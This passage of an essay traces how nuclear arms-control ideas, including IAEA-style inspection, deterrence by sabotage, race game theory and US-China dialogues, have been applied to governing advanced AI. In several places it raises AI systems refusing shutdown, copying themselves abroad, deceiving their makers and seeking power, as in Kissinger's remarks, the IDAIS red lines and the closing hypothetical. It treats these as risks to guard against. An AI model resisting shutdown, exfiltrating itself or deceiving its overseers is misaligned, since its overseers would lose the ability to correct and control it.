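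The agency seems inconsistent with what Kissinger and Allison had said about sovereignty. They could answer that the Baruch plan's authority would have owned the bomb, while the IAEA doesn't own any country's reactors and only checks what happens to the material in them. Whether this answer works depends on what inspectors do.

### What the inspectors do

The IAEA, founded in 1957, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). A state first declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. Each site then counts its material and sends the agency an itemized list of all of it, with the type, quantity, form and exact location, and any change since the last report. Inspectors visit to check the lists and use cameras and seals to monitor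 the material between visits.

At headquarters, analysts compare the state's figures with what the inspectors found, and both with outside information such as trade data, news reports and tips from other governments. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) attributes the system's success to this overlap, because a state that lies has to make its lies consistent with several sources at once. The agency reaches a conclusion about each country roughly once a year, and if it finds a violation, it can report the country to the United Nations Security Council.

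*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), a Cambridge University study, gives the fullest description of a counterpart for AI. Advanced chips would take the place of uranium. Each chip would have an identity number in a registry, so that auditors could track it from factory to data centre. Data centres would report how they used their chips, and auditors could check these reports by sending coded challenges to random chips. A chip that did not respond in time might be running a secret job. Companies would declare any training run above a set amount of computation before it began. Evaluators would then test the model, for example to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

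The final test is the hardest part of the nuclear system to copy. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that an inspector who weighs uranium doesn't have to decide whether it is dangerous, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. They also note that IAEA inspectors earn between 80,000 and 130,000 dollars a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn several million.

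Belfield has a good reply to the complaint that AI is too intangible to inspect. If the trends of 2024 continue, the largest training run of 2030 would need tens of millions of chips and as much electricity as a city of a million people. Many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies worldwide, fewer than supply most controlled nuclear equipment. But Belfield assumes that the best models will keep needing the most computation, and acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, would weaken the scheme.

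### Whether inspection solves the problem of sovereignty

States would have to concede much less under inspection than under ownership, and inspection would probably be enough for most of them. It solves the problem least well for the United States and China, the two countries Kissinger and Allison cared about most.

Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, complains that writers on AI conflate two kinds of nuclear inspection. The IAEA inspects a state's civilian programme to make sure that it is only civilian. Arms control treaties let rivals check each other's weapons. The NPT let the five recognized nuclear powers keep their arsenals and did not require them to open these to the IAEA. When Washington and Moscow finally allowed missile inspections, they used their own inspectors. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk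 and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral treaties rely on such mutual inspection 95 per cent of the time.

An IAEA for AI could therefore follow the nuclear example and exempt the leading countries, which would leave the most dangerous systems uninspected. If it inspected American and Chinese laboratories too, both governments would have to accept a level of scrutiny that the IAEA never obtained for nuclear arsenals. The chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague is a more encouraging precedent, since the United States and China both accept its inspections, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues would model a new AI body on it. But both countries had agreed to give up chemical weapons altogether, whereas neither plans to give up AI.

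Secrecy makes this worse. In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but every visit was also a chance to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. Daley expects the same problem in data centres, where the access that proves a company is complying may also reveal how it trains its models. Chips that confirm how they have been used without disclosing the details could help. Daley also suggests a more modest agreement, in which each side declares its large training runs but does not have to limit them. That would reduce surprises, and rivals could accept it more easily than a cap.

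In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage argues from the Iranian case that such a body would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. Even a good inspectorate could only detect violations. Governments would still have to decide how to respond, and they could disagree.

### Nuclear winter, taboos and chip controls

Some critics think the comparison misdescribes the danger. In February 2024, two Stanford researchers, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack, argued in *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war. After a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could block the sun and cause harvests to fail far from any target. The harm would spread through connected systems in ways nobody can predict exactly. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack saw AI already disrupting societies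 in this way through disinformation and fake media. They warned that equating AI with the sudden effects of an attack would bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that had made the arms race so dangerous.

They were criticizing the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, and the criticism applies less to Kissinger and Allison, who were interested in how rivals learned restraint and said little about blasts. Nuclear winter is not a milder prospect either, because it could starve people in countries that took no part in the war. But the criticism matters for the remedy. A nuclear winter has a single cause that two leaders can agree to avoid. If AI does its damage through thousands of ordinary uses, there may be nothing comparable for Biden and Xi to renounce.

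McNamara was more sympathetic and tried to separate the nuclear lessons that apply to AI from those that don't. One lesson that might apply is the stigma attached to governments that seek nuclear weapons outside the NPT. Another is reciprocal risk reduction, in which one power takes a small voluntary step and invites others to match it. McNamara thought the European Union might go first, partly because it lagged behind and had less to lose. For the same reason, its restraint might not impress Washington or Beijing. McNamara also recognized that nuclear scientists had worked for governments while AI experts have closer ties to commercial interests, and that the nuclear treaties themselves were in poor shape. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the last treaty limiting long-range ones.

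*AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023), an article on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website, The Strategist, raised an objection that was more political than technical. In October 2022 the Biden administration had restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. A year later, as Biden and Xi met in San Francisco, the article called it "an unlikely proposition" that Washington could persuade Beijing to help stop the spread of dangerous AI while enforcing controls aimed at China itself.

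Allison answered those who considered talks with China "a fool's errand" by arguing that the Soviet Union had been an even deadlier enemy, yet the two sides had found common interests. He could have added that the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War and still signed treaties with Moscow. But his own ranking explains why the Australians had a point. The superpowers cooperated on non-proliferation after both had the bomb and each had accepted the other as a nuclear power. The chip controls are meant to keep China from catching up. Allison reported in 2024 that the American national security community was virtually unanimous that the United States must stay ahead in AI, so Beijing had little reason to expect Washington to accept it as an AI power in the same way.

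### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

Gibbons (2026) wrote in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that by September 2026 the nuclear comparison seemed to have "won out" over its competitors. But people used it to support opposite policies. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to win the race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called that race "Manhattan Project 2". Both were thinking of the years before 1945, when the aim was to build the bomb first, whereas Kissinger and Allison had drawn their lessons from the decades afterwards.

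In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang adapted mutual assured destruction (MAD) to AI. Under their proposal, "mutual assured AI malfunction", states would deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any attempt. This adds the threat of retaliation that the nuclear analogy had lacked, but a state would have to notice in time that its rival was getting close, and a mistaken attack on a data centre could start a war. In *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, Jones (2025) called the analogy "provocative". He accepted that nuclear institutions would not work unchanged for AI, and thought this was a reason for nuclear experts to get involved, since they know how rivals build norms and manage escalation.

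The idea of an agency also survived. The United Nations Secretary-General supported one in 2023, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world may need "something like an IAEA" (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues went much further than Kissinger and Allison in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). They drafted a pact, led by the United States and China, that would cap the size of training runs, track chips and ban research leading towards superintelligence. They admitted that the political will for it does not exist.

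Nuclear specialists have become some of the comparison's more careful critics. Gibbons quotes an objection by Panda and Christopher LaRoche that the nuclear world has no equivalent to releasing a powerful capability for the public to use and improve. Hatz defends the comparison, arguing that it doesn't need close similarity because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. This is a fair defence of research, but a weaker one of ministers' speeches, which usually make the comparison in order to recommend the policy. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argued in an October podcast episode, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks.

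The presidential conversation on AI arms control was still under discussion as a proposal when Donald Trump received Xi in Washington on 24 September 2026. Chris McGuire, who had worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department and later led AI policy towards China in Biden's National Security Council, wrote that day in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* that a deal was "extremely unlikely today". He thought Washington could take steps to make one more likely later.

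## International relations writers and the AI arms race

Kissinger and Allison searched nuclear history for ways rivals had learned restraint. Other foreign-policy writers took a simpler idea from the same period, the arms race, in which each state builds weapons because it fears what the other is building. People applied this metaphor to AI in support of opposite policies. Some wanted the United States to speed up so that China could not win, while others wanted both countries to slow down because a race leaves little time for safety.

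### The security dilemma

Both positions start from what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. A state that arms only to protect itself makes its rivals less safe, because they cannot be sure what it intends. They arm in response, which seems to confirm the first state's fears, and all of them end up poorer and in more danger even if none wanted a war. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

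AI may make attack both easier than defense and hard to distinguish from it. In spring 2026 Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model that had found a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system used to run firewalls. The skill that helps a defender repair software also helps an attacker break into it, and the attacker needs only one flaw while the defender has to find them all. In May Anthropic urged American policymakers "to lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China, which it presented as protection against authoritarian governments. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a working paper for Stanford University's Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wrote that Xi Jinping could reasonably suspect that the United States would use its lead for a cyberattack before China caught up.

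Uncertainty makes the dilemma worse. Nobody can reliably measure what an AI system can do, so two countries might go to war, each expecting to win, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

### When racing stops paying

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, helps explain why people who agree that a rivalry exists give opposite advice. In the following example, two countries each decide whether to race to build superintelligence or hold back. The numbers are illustrative, and higher numbers are better.

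| What the countries do | No risk of catastrophe | 10% chance of a shared loss of 50 if anyone races |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one races | 10 for the racer, 0 for the other | 5 for the racer, −5 for the other |
| Both race | 4 each | −1 each |

Without the risk of catastrophe, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets a payoff of 10 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 4 instead of 0 if the rival races. This creates a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 4, although each would get 6 if both held back. Inspectors alone would not solve it, because a country would want to race even if it knew its rival was holding back.

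A 10 per cent chance of losing 50 lowers each country's payoff by 5 on average, whichever of them raced. Racing alone now brings only 5, which is less than the 6 from mutual restraint. But if the rival races, joining in is still better than falling behind, with a payoff of −1 instead of −5. The best choice now depends on what the other side will do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though each is tempted to run after a hare.

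In this example, a country should hold back if it is at least 80 per cent confident that its rival will do the same. If racing carried a 20 per cent risk instead, 40 per cent confidence would be enough. Inspections could provide that confidence without catching every violation. Trust becomes unnecessary if a second racer adds enough danger. Suppose one racer brings a 10 per cent risk and two bring 20 per cent. A country whose rival is racing would then get −6 by racing too and −5 by holding back, so it should hold back whatever its rival does.

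In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the AI race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from their opponents' assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons, and argue that this same prospect makes racing dangerous. Only a very sudden leap in capability could provide such an advantage, they reply, since rivals could keep up with a gradual one. They add that people are most likely to lose control during a sudden leap, and that a rival who saw it coming would have reason to attack first. The winner's own citizens would also be at risk, because whoever controlled such a system might escape every check on their power.

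A government could still conclude that it should race. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If Washington regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as extinction, it will build. Inspections that reduced the chance of China building one to 5 per cent would reverse the decision.

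Some economists still model the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure. This result depends on leaving catastrophe out of the definition. The paper justifies the omission by calling defeat by a rival an immediate danger and misaligned AI a later one. The definition is a poor measure of a country's real interests, but it may accurately describe how governments think.

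In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues tried to find when each game applies. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Their model has a leading country and a lagging one, and they set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent, based on surveys of AI researchers. Depending on the other values, both countries pause, both race, both pause only if they trust each other, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. A race is hardest to avoid when the two countries are nearly level.

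Roussel and colleagues concede that there seems to be little room for a pause now, but they think growing fear of catastrophe is creating more. Most of their evidence consists of open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of what Xi or Trump believes. They also cite an earlier model, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which knowing too much about a rival's progress leads both sides to neglect safety. Inspections help if they confirm that nobody is racing, but a report that the other side is six months from winning might lead a country to speed up.

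### Bringing in the companies

In August 2023, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman described a prisoner's dilemma between Washington and Beijing in their Foreign Affairs article *The AI Power Paradox*. Bremmer is a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Suleyman, a founder of DeepMind, then headed another AI company, Inflection AI. They wrote that each government feared the other gaining an edge more than any theoretical danger from the technology, and that both would therefore regard a pause as "foolish unilateral disarmament" (Bremmer and Suleyman 2023).

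Bremmer and Suleyman thought this view overestimated what governments could control. Outside China, a handful of companies decided what the models could do and who could use them. Finished models were also easy to copy, and Meta's Llama-1 had leaked onto the internet within days of its release. A single dangerous model from the least careful company or country might harm everyone, so rules would have to cover the whole world. For the same reasons, Bremmer and Suleyman considered the nuclear comparison increasingly outdated.

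They proposed three kinds of institution. A scientific panel, modelled on the one for climate change, would establish the facts. The United States and China would agree on limits. A third party would police those limits, and chips and data centres would be monitored with arms-control methods. A "Geotechnology Stability Board" would respond to emergencies, as the Financial Stability Board does for banks, and could order the removal of an extremely dangerous model from the internet. Companies would attend summits and sign agreements, but states would keep the final veto.

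Loss of control is a small but important part of Bremmer and Suleyman's argument. They called it "admittedly speculative" and listed it after disinformation and autonomous warfare, but they also wrote that the threat of AI that copied itself and escaped control would give the United States and China strong reasons to cooperate.

Suleyman headed an AI company, so he had an obvious interest in arguing that AI companies should help write the rules. He and Bremmer disclosed his position and warned that companies might bend regulation to their own advantage, but a final veto for states would not prevent that if companies had already shaped the text. Their demand for rules without gaps is also hard to reconcile with their account of two governments too suspicious of each other to pause. Their proposal for a scientific panel proved easier to advance. Bremmer later sat on the United Nations advisory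 body that recommended one, which is better evidence of influence than timing alone, although other people had proposed the same thing.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang looked for a way for rival states to show restraint without having to trust each other. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarizes their strategy as deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. The best-known part is deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

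In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected a state that saw a rival close to superintelligence to try to stop it. The state would begin by spying, then perhaps use an insider to sabotage the project covertly. It might next launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, missile strikes. If every government knew this in advance, none would expect to gain from racing for dominance. To make the threat less likely to lead to war, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommended that states agree on the steps of escalation, build data centres away from cities and allow some mutual inspection.

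They rejected a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and neither side could verify the other's compliance. They also rejected an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because China would notice the site and probably not wait for the project to succeed. They recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warned that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote this passage.

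Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, object that companies and governments may learn to protect AI projects from hackers and saboteurs. Missiles would then be the only remaining threat, making the arrangement dangerously unstable. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a government would attack a nuclear power over what looked like harmless computing, especially while many politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a state might still risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself very rapidly, though by then it might be too late.

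Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They argued that states would threaten sabotage whether or not anyone wrote about it, so the sensible course was to make those threats more stable. This is a good answer to the charge that the idea is reckless, but a weaker one to the doubt about whether leaders would recognise the danger in time to act.

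### What the country behind might do

Ferguson feared an attack on Taiwan instead. The most advanced chips come almost entirely from the island, which China claims, and Anthropic had estimated that tighter export controls could give America about eleven times China's computing power. Ferguson argued that Xi's obvious move would be to take control of the chip supply. Xi might not even need to invade, because China could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to resist.

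Ferguson proposed détente, a deliberate easing of tension, based on the AI arms control that Kissinger had recommended in 2023. Washington and Beijing would prevent others from obtaining models as capable as Mythos, and companies would stop selling ever stronger models to the public. He compared the leading American companies to the five Mafia families in *The Godfather*, competing for a new market with no authority able to restrain them.

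Ferguson also argued that China should want limits now, because it is behind and therefore vulnerable, whereas the Soviet Union would not discuss them until it had caught up with the United States. This is doubtful, because an agreement that froze the existing gap might look to Beijing as the Baruch plan did to Moscow. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the country that is behind is also the one most tempted to continue while the other pauses. Ferguson is more convincing when he applies the security dilemma directly and says that the United States should restrain itself because its lead frightens China.

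Ferguson warns in his last pages that "an alien intelligence" of humanity's own making may destroy it. But most of the paper is about war, crime and weapons, and his main support for this warning is a comparison with horses, borrowed from another historian, Matthew Lowenstein. American farms had about 20 million horses in the 1910s and 1.6 million in 1974, after engines had taken over their work. The comparison shows what can happen to a species that a stronger one no longer needs, but not how AI would gain that power over people.

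Chorev and Predd (2025), who come from American defence research, were more cautious about the future. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, published in Foreign Affairs, they pointed out that presidents rarely choose their crises. The attacks of September 2001 ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce America's commitments abroad, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset Biden's plan to concentrate on China. In each case officials had seen the underlying trends but had not planned for the worst version of them. Chorev and Predd wanted Washington to prepare for AI with steps that would "mitigate risks and turbocharge U.S. competitiveness".

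Some international relations writers present two policies together, one to avoid losing to China and one to avoid losing control of AI. In practice the two can conflict, because either outcome might be the worst case. A government that skips safety tests to avoid losing to China makes losing control of AI more likely.

### Chip controls and the race to win

American policy mostly followed the competitive version of the metaphor. The Biden administration issued its chip controls on China on 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, called the rules "a genuine landmark" in US-China relations. They stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling China their best AI chips. They also restricted the means of making such chips, including some tools that only American companies produced, as the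 Commerce Department's export-control bureau explained in a briefing that month (BIS 2022). The stated reason was military, and CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* quotes the bureau's summary, which refers to chips "used in military applications".

According to The Japan Times, officials at the Pentagon and the National Security Council had arms control as a second purpose. If the Chinese armed forces could not get the chips, their work on AI weapons might slow, and governments would have time to agree on rules. The newspaper said those rules might prevent dangers such as autonomous killer robots and computers that lock out their makers.

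This was an unusual use of the term "arms control", which normally refers to an agreement between rivals. Here one side denied something to the other, and China had no part in the decision and no reason to regard it as restraint. The controls also do not show that officials had adopted the catastrophic framing early. The newspaper's account appeared months later, after ChatGPT's release, when talk of machines escaping control had become much more common.

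Under President Trump, winning the AI race became the declared aim. Vice President J. D. Vance told the Paris summit in 2025 to worry less about safety, and in March 2026 the White House described its national strategy as "global AI dominance". In May Trump postponed an order that would have created a voluntary review of powerful new models, telling reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way. He signed a weaker version on 2 June. In September he proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a statement quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

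The administration sometimes acknowledged that AI could cause a catastrophe. Ferguson quotes the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warning that somebody might use biological data to create something "10 times worse than Covid". Bessent also said that if America did not win in AI, it was "game over". Ferguson took the fear of mass death as a reason for détente, but Bessent saw it as compatible with trying to win.

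Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the most developed argument for this combination in June 2024. He thought superintelligence might escape control, and wanted the United States to build a large enough lead that it could use some of that time to work on safety. It could also use the lead to persuade China to accept common rules. The plan makes sense if the lead is long enough and the leader does slow down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would wait, or that the Trump administration would use the time for safety, in which it had shown little interest. They add that a close race could end in an American defeat.

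### Whether talk of a race creates one

Rendall and colleagues also question whether the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and little in China's public statements or behaviour to suggest that it wants to get there first. The US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that "US-associated actors" had constructed and promoted almost all of the race narrative. The danger is that American claims of a race may prompt China to start racing.

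The usual reply is that the competition exists whatever people call it. Chorev and Predd took it as a fact that both governments had made leadership in AI a strategic goal. In October 2025, campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued against them by citing Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan the month before to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

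Wu's announcement makes it hard to claim that Americans invented the whole contest. But it described a company's plan, not a national programme, and a state can compete over chips, exports and military technology without racing to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman made the same distinction in 2024, when they judged that most American politicians wanted a general technological advantage and had not yet committed to a race for superintelligence.

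The effect of calling AI competition a "race" depends on which game the United States and China are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma the word changes little, because each country would race anyway. In a stag hunt, each country acts on what it expects the other to do, so a US president who tells China that a race is under way may leave it with too little confidence in American restraint to hold back itself. The objection to the word therefore applies most strongly to people who take catastrophe seriously. Those who don't can more consistently say that they are only describing the world as it is.

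### How the argument reached foreign-policy writers

Technology executives co-wrote two of the four main texts. In a video about his essay with Suleyman, Bremmer called him "my good friend" and said that a year earlier no head of state he met had asked about AI. Bremmer (2023) said in *The AI power paradox* that the subject now came up at every meeting, partly because the technology had suddenly become so powerful. By his account, leaders were already asking about AI when he and Suleyman published their essay.

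It is clearer how the idea spread in the case of the deterrence strategy. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (June 2023), a survey Hendrycks co-wrote for people concerned with AI safety, argued that competitive pressure makes states more willing to risk extinction than defeat. Less than two years later, the same argument appeared in a national security strategy co-written by Schmidt, who had earlier brought Kissinger to the subject. CAIS then urged policymakers on its website to put the strategy into practice. This is strong evidence that particular people brought an idea from AI safety into writing on deterrence, though no known official text has adopted mutual sabotage as policy.

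Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and a narrow interest exaggerated foreign threats. The co-authored texts only partly fit that description. Suleyman wanted binding rules for companies, including his own, and Schmidt and Wang opposed the crash programme that would have suited many AI suppliers. But neither text included a call for the companies to stop, and both gave people from the industry a large say in how foreign-policy readers understood the danger. Ferguson had no industry co-author, but he too relied on "one leading technologist" for his most frightening example, a lethal virus that he called "respiratory AIDS".

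## Unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese

In a stag hunt, each government's willingness to hold back depends on what it expects the other to do. American and Chinese officials held only one formal meeting devoted to AI before 2026, so they had few chances to learn each other's intentions. Scientists, retired diplomats and company staff from the two countries met more often, and hoped what they discussed would reach people in power.

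### How Track II works

Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, coined the term Track II in 1981 to distinguish unofficial talks from Track I, diplomacy between governments. Participants can't commit anyone to anything, so they can try out ideas that a minister could not raise without seeming to make an offer. *The Path to AI Arms Control* describes participants as people "chosen for their judgment and fairness".

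Hosts usually invite retired officials, military officers and academics. Talks on AI also attract computer scientists and people from the industry. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff of OpenAI and Anthropic had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023, with the White House's knowledge. Most Chinese participants work for state universities and institutes, so they have closer ties to their government, and less independence from it, than the Americans have with theirs.

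Foundations, universities and think tanks generally pay for these talks. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019, with support from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, both founded by wealthy businessmen. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who then headed Brookings, wrote about the dialogue together in 2020. Their subject was AI in weapons and war, an older concern than catastrophic AI risk.

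Most meetings leave little public record. Participants are usually allowed to repeat what they heard but not to say who said it, and many hosts publish only a short summary. Points made in the meetings reach officials when a participant briefs a ministry afterwards or already advises one.

Unofficial talks can take years to influence policy. At the Pugwash conferences, a series of unofficial meetings on nuclear weapons, American scientists told Soviet colleagues that missile defences would speed up the arms race. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still defended them as a way to save lives. The Soviet Union signed the treaty limiting them in 1972, and historians give the scientists part of the credit.

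### Kissinger's last visit to Beijing

Kissinger was 100 when he met Xi Jinping in Beijing on 20 July 2023, travelling as a private citizen. Two months earlier he had told The Economist that machines might soon "refuse to be shut off", a danger he had not mentioned in his 2018 essay. Bove (2023), in *U.S. and China are in a ‘classic pre-World War I situation’*, quotes his reason for taking it seriously: "Many genius scientists believe that—and they know more than I do." Few others in these eight cases said so plainly that they relied on scientists.

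It isn't clear how much Kissinger and Xi said about AI. Kissinger and Allison's Foreign Affairs article that October doesn't mention the trip, though it cites their discussions with "key scientists in both governments" as a reason to expect productive talks. The visit is good evidence that Kissinger had access to Xi, but not that he changed Xi's mind about AI.

### The scientists' dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began that autumn at Ditchley Park, an English country house. Its founders were the computer scientists Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Zhang Ya-Qin. A reference in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, dates the meeting to 18–20 October 2023 and lists 19 names. Nearly all are researchers, but they include Edward Felten, who had advised the Obama White House on technology.

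The group's statements became more specific at its next meeting, in Beijing in March 2024. The scientists warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", as quoted in Hi-Network's *Western and Chinese researchers identify red lines to prevent AI existential risks*. They compared the cooperation they wanted to the efforts that had helped prevent nuclear war between the superpowers. They also proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, whatever its developer hopes to gain. Under the proposal, an AI system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, deceive its makers, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks.

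The Beijing meeting is also the best-documented case of scientists making a point directly to officials. On the second day, they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and discussed existential risk with them. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, published by the American non-profit FAR.AI, states that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". FAR.AI helped to run the dialogues, so it had an incentive to report a warm reception. Even so, the account shows that both Chinese and foreign scientists made the argument to Chinese officials in person.

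In Venice that September, the group proposed ways to enforce the red lines. Developers would have to show their governments that a model could not cross them, and an international body would set common standards. Countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance, according to the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The scientists also wanted national safety authorities to register models, report incidents to one another and prepare for emergencies. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, signed the statement. Futurism found it detailed about remedies but "relatively vague" about how the dangers might arise. Reviewers made a similar complaint about Kissinger's books.

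A fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt with misalignment, and the fifth, in London, with attackers' use of AI. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* describes a call for states to recognize a common threat from the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Governments can agree on this threat more easily than on machines escaping control, since countering it resembles nuclear non-proliferation.

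### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese side. They issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology. The two governments held no second round while Biden was president.

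Six months later, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They added that both countries should develop military AI prudently. The nuclear commitment covers only launch decisions, so it would not stop a company in either country from building an AI system that nobody could switch off.

The United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions. In Lima, China joined them in that commitment.

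### Trump and Xi in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. At the first meeting, in Beijing, they agreed to start talks between their governments on AI. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) points out that the White House's account of the visit dealt mainly with trade. Economic officials took up the subject of AI. When Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September for trade talks, the two sides also discussed a way to contact each other about AI.

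Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later produced a short text. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists AI seventh, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta. The governments would set up an "AI Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The next exchange in the dialogue would be in November.

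The White House published almost the same sentences, but with "Super Intelligence (SI)" in place of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two versions and explains that Trump coined the term because he disliked the word AI. The term therefore means AI in general, not superintelligence as AI safety researchers use the word. Its appearance in an American diplomatic text is not a sign that the government had accepted Bostrom's argument, though a reader could easily mistake it for one. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text does not use it.

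Bessent described the plans in more detail on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

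If an American company found that one of its models had copied itself to servers abroad, someone would have to decide whether that counted as an incident, and whether telling Beijing would also reveal a weakness China could exploit. Without an agreed threshold, officials would have to settle both questions during a crisis, when they would have good reasons to say nothing.

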